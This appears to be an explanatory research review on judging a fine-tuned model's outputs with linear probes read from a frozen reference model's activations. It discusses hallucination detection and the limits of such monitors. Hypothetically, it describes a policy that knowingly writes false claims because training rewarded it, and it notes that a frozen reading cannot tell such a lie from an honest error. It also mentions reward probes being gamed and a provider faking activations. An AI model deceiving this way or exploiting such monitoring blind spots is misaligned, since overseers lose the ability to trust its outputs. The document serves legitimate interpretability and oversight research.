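# Judging a fine-tuned policy's outputs through a frozen reference model's internal activations

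## Reading one model's text through another model's activations

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Developers train it in several rounds and can keep a copy from an earlier round with its weights fixed. The newer model writes a text, the older copy processes it, and a small classifier scores the text from the numbers the copy computes internally, called activations. Researchers have used this arrangement to look for false statements, padding in written-out reasoning, and exercises of the right difficulty. It is unclear whether the score describes only the text or also the model that wrote it.

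### Models, checkpoints and probes

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token enters the network as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vector something computed from that token and the ones before it. The vectors at a given layer are the model's activations at that layer. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) studies models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, in which each vector holds between 3,584 and 5,120 numbers. After the last layer, the network turns the vector into probabilities for the next token. The software draws a token using these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

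A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved during training. Supervised fine-tuning trains a general model further on example prompts paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, something scores them, and the update makes high-scoring responses more likely. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a loop of generation, assessment and training. The model being trained is called the policy, and the reference model is a frozen copy, usually the checkpoint from right after supervised fine-tuning. Many training setups already keep a reference model in memory to compute the KL penalty, which grows as the policy's token probabilities move away from the reference model's.

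The small classifier is a probe. In its simplest, linear form it computes

score = w · h + b

where h is a vector of activations, w holds one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. The score is high when h lies far along the direction in which w points. As Tsatsos notes, the probe sees only that component of h, and movement at right angles to w leaves the score as it was.

Fitting w and b requires labelled text. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) asked models for long, fact-heavy answers, such as biographies of famous people. A second model with web search then marked each name, date or citation as supported or not, and each token got the label of the item it belonged to. Training a linear probe adjusts w and b until the scores predict these labels, and leaves the language model unchanged. When the researchers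 planted 904 errors in Wikipedia passages, the labelling caught 729 of them. A probe trained this way therefore learns to predict the second model's labels, which are usually but not always correct.

The usual measure of a probe is its AUC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Obeso and colleagues' linear probe on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 reached 0.87 at distinguishing fabricated items from supported ones. AUC measures only ranking, so a probe with a decent AUC can still be mediocre at flagging fabrications. Their best probes, which also added small trainable weights to the language model, caught about 70% of fabricated items in long texts while flagging 10% of supported ones.

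A good AUC also doesn't show that the activations were needed. Dangerous requests tend to use dangerous words, which can be detected by simply counting words. A text-only baseline, a classifier given only the words, checks for this. Tsatsos used a prompt set in which both classes contain the same alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process and how to kill a person. The probes beat the baseline by 0.15 to 0.20 AUC on this set, but by as little as 0.03 for some models on a second set.

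### The procedure

In *Drop the Act*, Parekh and Goyal (2026) apply the method to reasoning models that keep writing after their answer is settled. The same steps work for other properties.

1. The policy receives a prompt and writes a response.
2. The software feeds the prompt and the response to the reference model. The reference model writes nothing. At each position it gets the token that the policy chose, whatever it would have chosen itself. The literature calls this teacher forcing or forced decoding. Since all the tokens are already there, the network can process them in parallel, in a single forward pass.
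3. The software records the activations at one layer, sometimes two, and pools them, which means combining the vectors of many tokens into one. Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, write the result as h(x) = Pool(Hidden(x; π_ref)), with x the text and π_ref the reference model.
4. The probe turns the pooled vector into a score.

The choice of pooling method can affect the result. Tsatsos averages over the last eight tokens of a prompt. Obeso and colleagues score every token and keep the highest score within each name or date. In a phrase like "born in 2002", only the final digits may be wrong, so averaging would dilute the signal. Parekh and Goyal's probe learns how to weight the tokens in each reasoning step, and they then average its output over the steps.

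People use the method partly because the policy cannot alter the reference model's activations, which, as Wolf and colleagues point out, depend only on the text and on frozen weights. The method is also fast. Parekh and Goyal scored one programming response with a single forward pass, which took about 319 milliseconds, compared with about 533 for a comparable training update of the policy.

### What re-feeding a text recovers

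Feeding a finished response back to the model that wrote it recovers the activations the model had while writing. The activations at each token depend on the weights and the tokens up to that point. Sampling is random, but each sampled token becomes part of the text, so the second pass has the same inputs as the first. CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) rely on this in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, noting that the prompt and response suffice to reconstruct the hidden states. In *TAILROLL* (2026), a system for speeding up reinforcement learning, a machine that takes over a half-written response can likewise rebuild the model's internal state from the tokens instead of receiving a stored copy.

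The recovery is exact in theory but only approximate on real hardware. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) explain in *DiFR* that a model performs the same mathematical operations when reading a known text as when writing it, but computers round their sums, and the rounding depends on the order of addition. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) traces how two programs with identical weights assign different probabilities to the same tokens. The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a tiny disturbance in these models can change which subnetworks run.

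Still, this noise is small compared with the effect of changing the weights. Karvonen and colleagues compared models with copies whose weights they had rounded to 4 bits, a common way to save memory. They could distinguish the copies from the originals with an AUC above 0.999, using compressed activations from just two output tokens. So running the policy's response through the reference model gives the reference model's activations for that text. Finding the activations the policy had while writing it requires running the policy as well.

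Matching activations also don't establish who wrote a text. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider could produce any text, run the advertised model over it afterwards, and hand over activations that pass every check. The check shows only that the advertised model computes those activations when given that text.

### Four combinations of writer and reader

With two models there are four ways to pair a writer with a reader.

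| Who wrote the text | Whose activations the probe reads | What the pairing is |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | Reference model | The usual training condition of the probe |
| Policy | Reference model | The frozen reading |
| Policy | Policy | The live reading |
| Reference model | Policy | A comparison: old text, new weights |

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) use three of the four combinations of text and activations. They trained their probes on the base model's activations over text that the base model had written. During reinforcement learning from feature rewards, they ran the probes on the base model's activations over the policy's text and used the scores as the reward. At test time they switched to the policy's own activations so that they didn't have to keep two models in memory.

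Relative to the probe's training conditions, the frozen reading changes only the writer of the text, while the live reading changes both the writer and the reader. The frozen reading may well be the safer use of the probe, but a new writer alone can make the probe less accurate. CH-Wang and colleagues kept the reader fixed, a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, and varied the source of the text. They trained probes to detect statements that the material in the prompt did not support. Probes trained on the model's own mistakes detected such mistakes with an F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, of 0.75 to 0.94 across three tasks. When the probes were trained on human-written text with errors added by editing, their scores on the model's mistakes fell to between 0.66 and 0.83. Some of that drop may come from differences in how people marked the errors and, for one task, from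 a smaller training set.

Reading one model's text through another model's activations predates its use in reinforcement learning. In *Q-Probe*, Li, Jelassi and colleagues (2024) trained a linear probe to choose the best of several candidate programs. Some of the programs came from an OpenAI model whose activations they couldn't access, so in one version of the experiment they used Code-LLaMA's activations instead. The gains with the OpenAI model were modest, which Li and colleagues attributed partly to the lack of access and partly to the model already being strong.

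The terminology in this literature can be misleading. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reports results from a "frozen probe", but only the probe stays fixed. It reads activations from each newly trained checkpoint rather than from a frozen reference model.

### Three things a score could be about

Prasad and colleagues print part of a generated biography of the actress Grace Kelly. It says that as a child she staged amateur plays at her family's estate, "Kylemore Manor", which is made up. Suppose a policy wrote this sentence and the reading from the frozen model's activations gave the name a high score for falsehood.

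The score might be tracking a property of the text itself. A false claim is false whoever makes it, and the sentence may also look invented because it is grand and oddly specific. A score based on such properties doesn't depend on facts about the writer, so it can apply to text that no model wrote. CH-Wang and colleagues tested their probes on human-written material, and those trained on the same sort of material reached F1 scores of 0.86 to 0.99. Because people wrote that material, the probes could not have been detecting traces of a model making a mistake as it wrote.

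The score might instead depend on which facts the reference model learned in training. If its training covered Grace Kelly's life well, its activations at an unfamiliar estate may differ from those at a name that appeared often in its training data. But if the policy learns an obscure, true fact in later training, the reference model's activations may look much as they would for a fabrication. Obeso and colleagues found a pattern consistent with this. They had each of five models check text by the others, and every probe did better on text from smaller models than on text from larger ones. They suggest that larger models state correct facts that the smaller models lack the knowledge to verify, but larger models might also just make subtler mistakes.

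Then there is what the policy computed as it wrote "Kylemore Manor", and this is what someone worried about a dishonest model would most like to learn. One policy might have had no information about the estate and produced a plausible name. Another might have picked the name up from faulty training data and represent it internally as fact. A third might represent the claim as false and write it anyway, because training rewarded vivid detail. Let all three produce the same biography from the same prompt. The frozen reading is

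score = w · Pool(Hidden(prompt, response; π_ref)) + b

and nothing on the right-hand side differs between the three cases. The reference model receives the same tokens, computes the same activations up to rounding, and the probe returns the same number for the guess, the honest error and the lie. A live reading has at least a chance of telling them apart, since it runs on the weights in which the three policies differ, provided that a probe fitted to the older model still works on the newer one.

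## What has to be true for the reading to say anything about the writer

The frozen score depends only on the text, so even a better probe on the reference model could not distinguish the guess, the honest error and the lie about "Kylemore Manor".

### What the score adds to the text

Let T be the prompt and response together, S the frozen score, and Z the policy's internal state as it wrote, for instance whether it represented the claim as false. With the reference model and the probe held fixed, S = g(T) for some function g. Anyone who has T can compute S, so learning S as well cannot change the probability of any state Z:

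P(Z | T, S) = P(Z | T)

The policy's state Z and the score S are independent given the text T, which means that once the text is known, the score adds no information about the state. Across many texts the two can still be correlated, perhaps strongly, because the state influences the policy's words and the words determine the score.

The general version of this is the data-processing inequality,

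I(Z; g(T)) ≤ I(Z; T)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, used it to question what probing can discover at all. They proved that the vectors BERT, an early language model, computes for a sentence hold no more information about a grammatical property than the sentence itself. Their topic was grammar, but the proof needs only that the activations are a deterministic function of the text, and that holds here too.

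Two policies with the same output distribution therefore get the same distribution of scores. Suppose a prompt asks for 37 × 48 and also contains, further down, an answer key with the number 1,776. One policy multiplies, while the other copies the number from the key. Both write "37 × 48 = 1,776", and no probe on the reference model can tell them apart, even with a thousand samples from each. A prompt with a wrong number in the key could separate them, because the copying policy would write that number. So a frozen reading can detect a hidden difference between policies only when that difference changes what they write.

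*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) divides a model's activations into a public part, which any model could compute from the same question, and a private part, such as whether this particular model retrieved a fact. The private part of the reference model's activations concerns the reference model's own retrieval, not the policy's.

### What a limited reader gains

The equation describes an observer with unlimited computing time, but a person reading a response doesn't carry out a large neural network's computations on it, so they can learn something new from the score.

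Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, worked this out formally. They fix a family V of predictors that an observer is able to use, such as all linear classifiers. H_V(Y | X) is then the lowest average log loss, a penalty for giving the right answer a low probability, that any predictor in V reaches when predicting Y from X. H_V(Y) is the same quantity without X. The usable information is the difference:

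I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information, which processing X cannot increase, but processing can increase it when V is smaller. Their example is an intercepted, encrypted message. It contains information about the opponent's plans, but someone who can't break the code learns nothing from it, so decrypting it creates usable information. Similarly, *Data Checklist* (2024) notes that a classifier learns more easily from a network's vectors than from counts of short word sequences, although the vectors contain no new information.

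The reference model would have to infer things about the writer from the text, and texts do seem to contain a lot of information about their writers. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked who wrote it. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews submitted to a 2020 machine learning conference, which few human readers could do. However, these were written answers rather than probe scores, and identifying a writer is different from knowing what the writer was thinking.

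But a large network doesn't always help. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) trained probes to distinguish human from AI authorship in German texts. On short chat messages, the typical probe had a sensitivity equivalent to an AUC of about 0.83, while a linear classifier using only word frequencies reached about 0.89. A frozen reading is worth using only where it beats such a text-only baseline.

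### Language models as models of their authors

There is reason to expect a reference model to pick up something about the writer as well as the words. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) claims that language models, while predicting the next word, sometimes form rough, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text, and that these representations then influence what the model writes. It argues that this happens because most documents have one author, and knowing what that author believes helps to predict the rest.

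Andreas illustrated this with a toy encyclopedia. One kind of author believed a set of statements A, another believed a different set B, and a third believed both sets, contradictions included. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 unsigned articles of ten statements each. A linear classifier reading the network's activations at the fifth token identified the kind of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for authors who believed A, it wrote A-type statements 89% of the time.

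Something similar happens with real text. Andreas describes a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews and found a single neuron that predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was positive. Fixing the neuron at a high or low value controlled the tone of the reviews the network generated. Andreas cautions that such results show only narrow parts of an author's state, useful for specific tasks, not a general-purpose representation of beliefs or goals.

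Later work replaced the human author with an artificial process whose hidden state the researchers know exactly. Shai, Marzen and colleagues found in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024) that transformers, the usual architecture of language models, linearly represent a running probability for each hidden state the process might be in. Balcells, Lee and colleagues extended this in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) to six ordinary language models prompted with letter sequences from 40 such processes. Linear probes recovered the correct probabilities with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.83 to 0.99 at the best layer. Moving the activations to an unrelated point in the same subspace made the models' predictions much worse, which suggests that the models use these estimates. *Emergent World Models and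 Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) also describes models that estimate a chess player's skill from the moves so far, and that play better or worse when researchers alter the estimate.

Andreas writes that the model represents "an agent likely to have produced that context". "Likely" here means likely given the reference model's training text, much of which people wrote. The policy is a program, and it has been trained further since the reference model was frozen. The reference model's reading therefore describes at best a plausible author, and applying that description to the policy requires further assumptions.

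### Four premises

An inference from the frozen score to the policy's state needs all of the following.

1. The property leaves a trace in the text.
2. The reference model represents the property when it reads that trace.
3. The policy produced the trace by a computation of the same kind.
4. The probe stays accurate on text that the policy writes.

We need the assumption about the policy's computation to tell whether the policy lied, but not to tell whether a response contains a false claim.

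The property being read must leave a trace in the text. Some properties leave none, as with the copied product, and a skilled deceiver would aim to write exactly what a sincere but mistaken writer would write. But perfect imitation is difficult, and weak evidence accumulates over a long text. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, measured this in a case with a known answer. While a small Gemma model wrote ordinary-looking text, Jerpelea pushed its activations along one of eight directions, switching to another about every 20 tokens. An ideal observer that knew the writer's exact token probabilities under each setting identified the active direction 76.2% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

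Each token supplied only about 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence, enough to shift the odds by 5 to 10%. If a property stayed constant for 100 tokens and the evidence added up, it would total at least 5 nats, or odds of about 150 to 1. So a lasting disposition may well be detectable in a long response even when no single sentence reveals it. A momentary state, such as the one behind a single invented name, has far less text in which to show up.

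A trace is also useless if the reference model can't interpret it. Jerpelea trained new models to read the steered text. A linear probe on the model that had learned from this text identified the active direction 57.7% of the time. Another model had learned only from the same writer's unsteered text, so it was roughly in the position of a frozen checkpoint reading a policy that has since changed. A probe on that model guessed the direction at better than chance but tracked the probabilities poorly. Desai and colleagues also found that familiarity mattered. Opus 5.5 did not identify the author of any of the 91 stories by writers it did not know.

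The defence is that the properties people usually want to detect, such as falsehood or harmfulness, were common in the reference model's training data. Prasad and colleagues argue that training a model to predict text encourages it to represent the hidden variables behind the text. A model may also represent more than it can express. Laubrock tested statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" on several base models, which have had no training as assistants. Some of them judged these statements badly when asked, yet probes on their activations separated true from false almost perfectly. This defence seems strong for general properties and weak for habits that the policy acquired after the reference model was frozen.

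The main argument for the premise about the policy's computation is that the policy begins as an exact copy of the reference model, and training can presumably reuse existing mechanisms more easily than it can build new ones. Prasad and colleagues cite this shared starting point to justify running their probes on the trained policy. They also tested this by letting the reward probes choose among 32 attempts to fix each hallucination. The success rates were essentially the same whether they ran the probes on the base model or the policy. Laubrock cites earlier work in which fine-tuning mostly strengthened existing mechanisms.

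But Laubrock's own results also show the limits of this argument. In these experiments, post-training (the stages that turn a base model into an assistant) mainly changed how a model turned its representation of a text into an answer, and changed the representation itself less. Two related models can therefore represent a claim in the same way but use that representation differently, and an accusation of lying depends on how the policy used it.

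A model's activations can contain information that its outputs don't use. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studied Maia-2, a chess model that predicts the moves of human players at a chosen skill rating. The study used positions where the model blunders at low ratings and finds the best move at high ones. Probes for 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a piece, were about 96% accurate on average, and this barely varied with the rating. Yet the share of best moves rose from 14.4% in the lowest rating band to 89.4% in the highest. Retraining only the final output layer raised the lowest band's share to 82.8%, so the information needed for better moves was already available in the layers below. The weights in those layers were identical throughout, which makes these cases more closely related than any policy is to its reference model after training.

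Shared ancestry is therefore decent evidence that the policy and the reference model represent similar things, at least until training has moved the policy far, but much weaker evidence that they use those representations in the same way. The KL penalty doesn't ensure that they do, since the multiplying and copying policies have the same token probabilities and would receive the same penalty.

A probe can fail badly on a new kind of text. When Laubrock applied a probe trained on newspaper articles to chat messages, its sensitivity on two Gemma models was equivalent to an AUC of about 0.37, meaning it tended to score the human messages as more AI-like than the AI ones. A policy in training also produces new kinds of text, and if the probe's score is the reward, training favours text that the probe overrates.

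This is the easiest premise to check, because a developer can collect recent responses from the policy, have them labelled, and measure the probe again. Prasad and colleagues did this for probes that they used to monitor their policy for hallucinations but not to reward it. In one setting, 85% of the flags were correct, and the monitor caught 56% of the hallucinations. Those figures come from the policy's own activations, but the same check works for a frozen reading. The check only compares the probe's output with labels for the text, so it can't reveal a change in how the policy came to write that text.

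### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a developer applies a probe to a frozen reference model's activations on 1,800 responses, each with one factual claim. Half the claims are false, and the probe flags 90% of the false ones and 10% of the true ones. Early in training, the policy represents 800 of the 900 false claims as false while writing them and is mistaken about the other 100. Later training data then present many of these falsehoods as fact. After that training, the policy writes the same 1,800 responses, word for word, but it represents only 300 of the false claims as false and is mistaken about the other 600.

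| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| False claims the policy "knew" were false | 800 | 300 |
| False claims the policy was mistaken about | 100 | 600 |
| True claims | 900 | 900 |
| Flagged, and the policy "knew" | 720 | 270 |
| Flagged, and the policy was mistaken | 90 | 540 |
| Flagged, though the claim was true | 90 | 90 |
| Flags that fell on a false claim | 90% | 90% |
| Flagged texts whose author "knew" | 80% | 30% |

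Bayes' rule gives the last row:

P(knew | flag) = P(flag | knew) × P(knew) / P(flag)

This is 0.9 × (800/1,800) / 0.5 = 0.8 early in training and 0.9 × (300/1,800) / 0.5 = 0.3 late in training. Only P(knew) has changed. The probe flags the same responses and is right about the text equally often, so its AUC is the same. If the developer had somehow established early on that 80% of the flagged responses were lies and kept using that figure, they would now overstate the share of lies by a factor of more than two. Relabelling the responses would not reveal the error, because every label about the text is still correct.

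The example assumes that lies and honest errors read exactly alike. If lies had a distinctive style, the texts would change as lies became rarer, and a probe trained on that style might detect the change. But there is no particular reason to expect a probe trained to detect falsehood to respond to that style.

### Why a live reading is not proof either

A live reading removes the need to assume that the policy computes as the reference model does, but it doesn't solve an older problem with probes. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) describes this problem as a disconnect between the probe and the model. Researchers train the probe after the model and for a different purpose. A successful probe shows that the activations correlate with a property, but the model may not use that information. Belinkov cites experiments in which probes recovered a property that was useless for the model's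 task. Two later reviews, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), repeat the warning.

Researchers can test whether a model uses part of its activations by deleting that part and checking whether the output changes. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, did this with a truth probe on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model instructed to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a learned dictionary that splits activations into separate features. Only about 12% of the features the probe weighted most were also among those the model's answer was most sensitive to. Deleting these shared features flipped between 13% and 27% of the true-or-false answers, depending on how many they deleted. Deleting features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random ones flipped 1%.

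*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) found an even sharper split for toxicity in a smaller Gemma model. Deleting the features specific to the probe cut its average score from about 103 to 41 but never changed the next token, while deleting those specific to the output changed the next token every time and hardly moved the score. The split was less clean for truthfulness. Deleting the probe's features changed the next token in a quarter of cases, so some of what a truth probe reads seems to affect what the model writes.

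A probe that beats chance may still read something the model doesn't use. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale* (2026) tested directions in three models that predict when a model will capitulate and change its answer. Removing the direction that scored 0.632, well above chance, had no effect, and neither did removing the one that scored 0.710. Removing the one that scored 0.778 reduced changed answers by 4.8 percentage points. Three models are too few to set a threshold, but weak probes probably deserve extra suspicion.

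*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) gives four criteria for calling a representation a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across domains, and use by the model. A high live score for the invented estate would show that the policy's activations at "Kylemore Manor" resemble those at known fabrications. To show that the policy was lying, a researcher would also need evidence that this representation affected what it wrote. One test could be to remove the direction and check whether the policy still produces the name. The same experiment on the reference model would show only how that model processes a sentence the policy has already written.

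## How much a model's own activations add to another model's

Reading the fine-tuned policy's own activations means running a model that keeps changing and rechecking the probe as it changes. Whether this is worth the effort depends on how much those activations add to the frozen reference model's. Several groups have measured something close to this by using one model's activations to judge another model's answers, then comparing the result with a probe on the model that gave the answers.

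### Predicting another model's mistakes

Ashuach and colleagues asked whether a model's activations hold information about its own mistakes that other models' activations lack. They recorded which questions each of three models from different developers (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B) answered correctly in five datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 questions each. Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA test factual recall, while MATH and GSM1K test mathematics.

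For each target model, the researchers trained linear probes to predict whether it would answer a question correctly. One probe used the target's own activations, and the others used an outside model's activations for the same question. The outside model was either one of the other two target models or an embedding model, which turns text into vectors for uses such as search. Every probe for a given target used the same training labels, the target's successes and failures, so only the source of the activations differed.

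All these probes read the last token of the question, before the target model writes anything, so they predict an answer rather than judge a finished one as a frozen reference model would. This makes the experiment a harder test for an outside model, which has no stated answer to compare with what it learned in training.

On the full test sets, probes on the target model's own activations had almost no advantage over probes on other models' activations. In mathematics, the outside probes did as well for every target. On factual questions, they did as well for Llama and Qwen, but Gemma's own probe was ahead by about 0.02 AUC. Gemma's activations were also usually the best outside source for predicting the other models' mistakes, so its lead probably reflects better activations in general rather than special information about itself.

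### The agreement confound

Ashuach and colleagues argue that this result is not evidence that models lack private information about their mistakes, because the models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones.

Suppose a probe on Gemma's activations predicted Gemma's own successes perfectly but picked up nothing specific to Llama. It would still be right about Llama on 80% of the factual questions. A good score on an ordinary sample could therefore mean either that neither model has private information, or that both do and Gemma's is a good substitute for Llama's.

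The researchers separated these possibilities by testing the same probes only on questions that one model of a pair answered correctly and the other incorrectly. On these questions Gemma's success means Llama's failure, so the perfect Gemma probe would be wrong about Llama every time. Knowing how hard a question is doesn't help either, since the question is the same whichever model got it right. The researchers still trained the probes on all the questions. An outside probe trained only on disagreements could have predicted its own model's success and reversed the answer.

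On questions where the two models disagreed, the target's own activations did better than the outside probes in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset. They still gave no advantage in mathematics, and the outside probes often did better on GSM1K, although each pair of models disagreed on only 142 to 216 of its questions.

The factual advantage was about 5%, meaning that the target's own probe closed about 5% of the gap between the best outside probe and a perfect score. When the researchers added a fourth outside reader, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3, the advantage in AUC was 0.015 to 0.034, and seven of the nine differences were statistically significant.

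These gains are small, and the questions are very hard. The published figures imply that on TriviaQA the targets' own probes averaged an AUC of about 0.50 to 0.57 on the disagreements, compared with about 0.75 on the full set for Gemma and Qwen. Choosing the best layer instead of averaging over layers raises the TriviaQA advantage to only 0.03 to 0.08.

The advantage may also arise because the target's own probe has better information, or because the outside probe does worse, since the outside model's private information leads to wrong predictions on these particular questions. Some outside probes did score slightly below 0.5. Both explanations require activations to contain information specific to one model, but they differ on how much a reader would gain by switching to the writer's activations.

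Ashuach and colleagues suggest that this private information reflects memory retrieval. The factual advantage was near zero in the early layers, appeared roughly a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the network, and then grew. Whether a model can recall a fact depends on its particular training, while the difficulty of a mathematical problem depends mostly on the problem. In another test, they replaced each question with a list of its names and nouns. Probes on these lists kept 54% to 75% of their above-chance performance on the factual datasets, but fell to chance on GSM1K. Much of the factual signal therefore seems to reflect whether the model recognises the things in the question.

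If that is right, a policy and its reference model should share most of this information, because they had the same pretraining. They would differ mainly on facts that the policy learned or forgot after the developer froze the reference model.

### Judging another model's finished text

A separate model that is given the answer also does well on ordinary samples. Obeso and colleagues had their five models, of 7 to 70 billion parameters, check one another's long answers, using the probes with added trainable weights. The AUC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the AUC for a model checking its own answers, and the researchers conclude that the probes mostly capture signs of factuality that don't depend on the model.

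When a probe on the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small was trained on answers from Llama 3.1 8B instead of Mistral's own, its AUC changed by no more than 0.02. The size of the probed model mattered more. Probes on larger models did better on every model's text, so a probe on a large, unrelated model judged a small model's text better than a probe on the small model itself. The larger models also had more added weights to train, which may explain part of their advantage.

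This result supports using a frozen model's activations to find fabricated names and dates. It is much weaker evidence about the internal state of the model that wrote the text, because the labels describe only the text. The test also pooled all the names and dates, including the many that all or none of these models had presumably learned. The agreement confound could therefore hide an advantage from reading the writing model's own activations, as it did on the full question sets.

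### Self-reports and outside predictions

Other researchers have compared models' statements about themselves with predictions by outsiders. *Looking Inward* (2024) trained a model to predict its own behaviour and a second model to predict the first one's behaviour from the same record. Every model tested predicted its own behaviour better than the second model did, which suggests that the record did not contain everything useful. Ashuach and colleagues note that this advantage often held only in simple settings.

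Later results conflict. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) made the same comparison between Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B and found no advantage for self-prediction. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) found that the explaining model's general ability mattered at least as much as whether it was explaining itself. However, *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models have private access to their own behaviour.

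A model's self-report can also be based only on the text. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) asked four models whether a sentence came from a high or low sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. The models did no better than chance on their own sentences, and no better on their own than on each other's. When the request was for a "crazy" sentence, they nearly always answered that the temperature was high. Song and colleagues propose counting a self-report as introspection only if it is more reliable than anything an outsider could do with the same amount of computation or less. That seems a fair standard for a live reading too, with the frozen reading as the outsider.

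When a self-advantage appears, it tends to be small. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), models explained decisions such as whether a patient has heart disease. Other models then used the explanation to predict what the first model would decide if details like the patient's age changed. The model's own explanations removed 30% to 36% of the prediction errors. Explanations by unrelated models that had given the same answer removed 28% to 33%, so roughly nine-tenths of the benefit did not depend on which model wrote the explanation.

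An earlier checkpoint of a policy is better suited than an unrelated model to judging it. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that models explained their own internal features better than other models did, even more capable ones, and that accuracy rose with the similarity between the explainer and its target. But a frozen copy cannot reflect later changes in the policy. In *Introspective Coupling* (2026), a model's explanations followed its own changing behaviour instead of the original model's, as long as the training explanations matched its current behaviour at least about 70% of the time.

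### A checkpoint and its successor

The agreement confound is likely to be worse for a policy and its reference model than for models from different developers. If the two agree on 95% of questions, a probe that tracks only the reference model's own successes will be right about the policy 95% of the time. High accuracy on ordinary samples is therefore weak evidence that the frozen reference model's activations reveal anything about the policy's state. Cases where the two models would answer differently are the informative ones.

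No published study seems to have tested activation probes on the disagreements between a checkpoint and its fine-tuned successor. The closest experiment is in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, 2026), which used checkpoints from a single pretraining run, and confidence ratings instead of probes. They worked with two sizes of Olmo 3 and with Marin 8B, open models whose developers publish intermediate checkpoints. For each, they trained an adapter, a small set of added weights, that makes the model rate an answer's chance of being correct from 0 to 9.

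Pairs of late checkpoints differed in correctness on about 3% to 16% of TriviaQA questions. The three unrelated models of Ashuach and colleagues differed on 16% to 23%, although the two groups scored answers differently, so the comparison is rough. Wang and colleagues call the questions on which two checkpoints differ a contrast set. Since exactly one of the two answers is correct, they convert the confidences p₁ and p₂ into the probability that checkpoint 1 has the correct one:

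p₁(1 − p₂) / [p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁)]

Two confidences of 0.8, for instance, both become 0.5.

One of their controls shows how high an AUC agreement alone can produce. They reused an early checkpoint's confidence in its own answers, unchanged, as the confidence in a later checkpoint's answers. Although this method uses no information from the later checkpoint or its answers, it reached an AUC of 0.80 to 0.85 on the full question sets, compared with exactly 0.5 on the contrast sets.

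In a second control, which closely resembles a frozen reading, the early checkpoint uses its own adapter to rate answers from later checkpoints. The table compares its AUC with that of the later checkpoints when they rate their own answers using an adapter trained on those checkpoints.

| Model and dataset | Early checkpoint, all questions | Later checkpoint, all questions | Early checkpoint, contrast sets | Later checkpoint, contrast sets |
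|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, TriviaQA | 0.869 | 0.890 | 0.729 | 0.795 |
| Marin 8B, TriviaQA | 0.866 | 0.901 | 0.748 | 0.840 |
| Olmo 3 32B, TriviaQA | 0.858 | 0.898 | 0.716 | 0.827 |
| Olmo 3 7B, Jeopardy | 0.864 | 0.888 | 0.805 | 0.855 |
| Marin 8B, Jeopardy | 0.877 | 0.890 | 0.843 | 0.825 |
| Olmo 3 32B, Jeopardy | 0.866 | 0.894 | 0.764 | 0.840 |

Across all questions, the early checkpoint trails by 0.01 to 0.04. On the contrast sets, it trails by 0.05 to 0.11 in five cases and leads in one. So an ordinary sample understates what the writer's own weights add, usually by a factor of two or more.

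The contrast-set gap probably overstates the later checkpoints' advantage. Later checkpoints are right more often, and an adapter that runs on their weights can exploit this without tracking knowledge of any particular fact. Wang and colleagues therefore report a second measure that gives equal weight to questions a model learned and questions it lost. On that measure, the later checkpoints still lead in the same five cases, but they pick the correct answer only about 2 to 5 percentage points more often. The adapters also learned from different sets of answers, which may explain some of the remaining difference.

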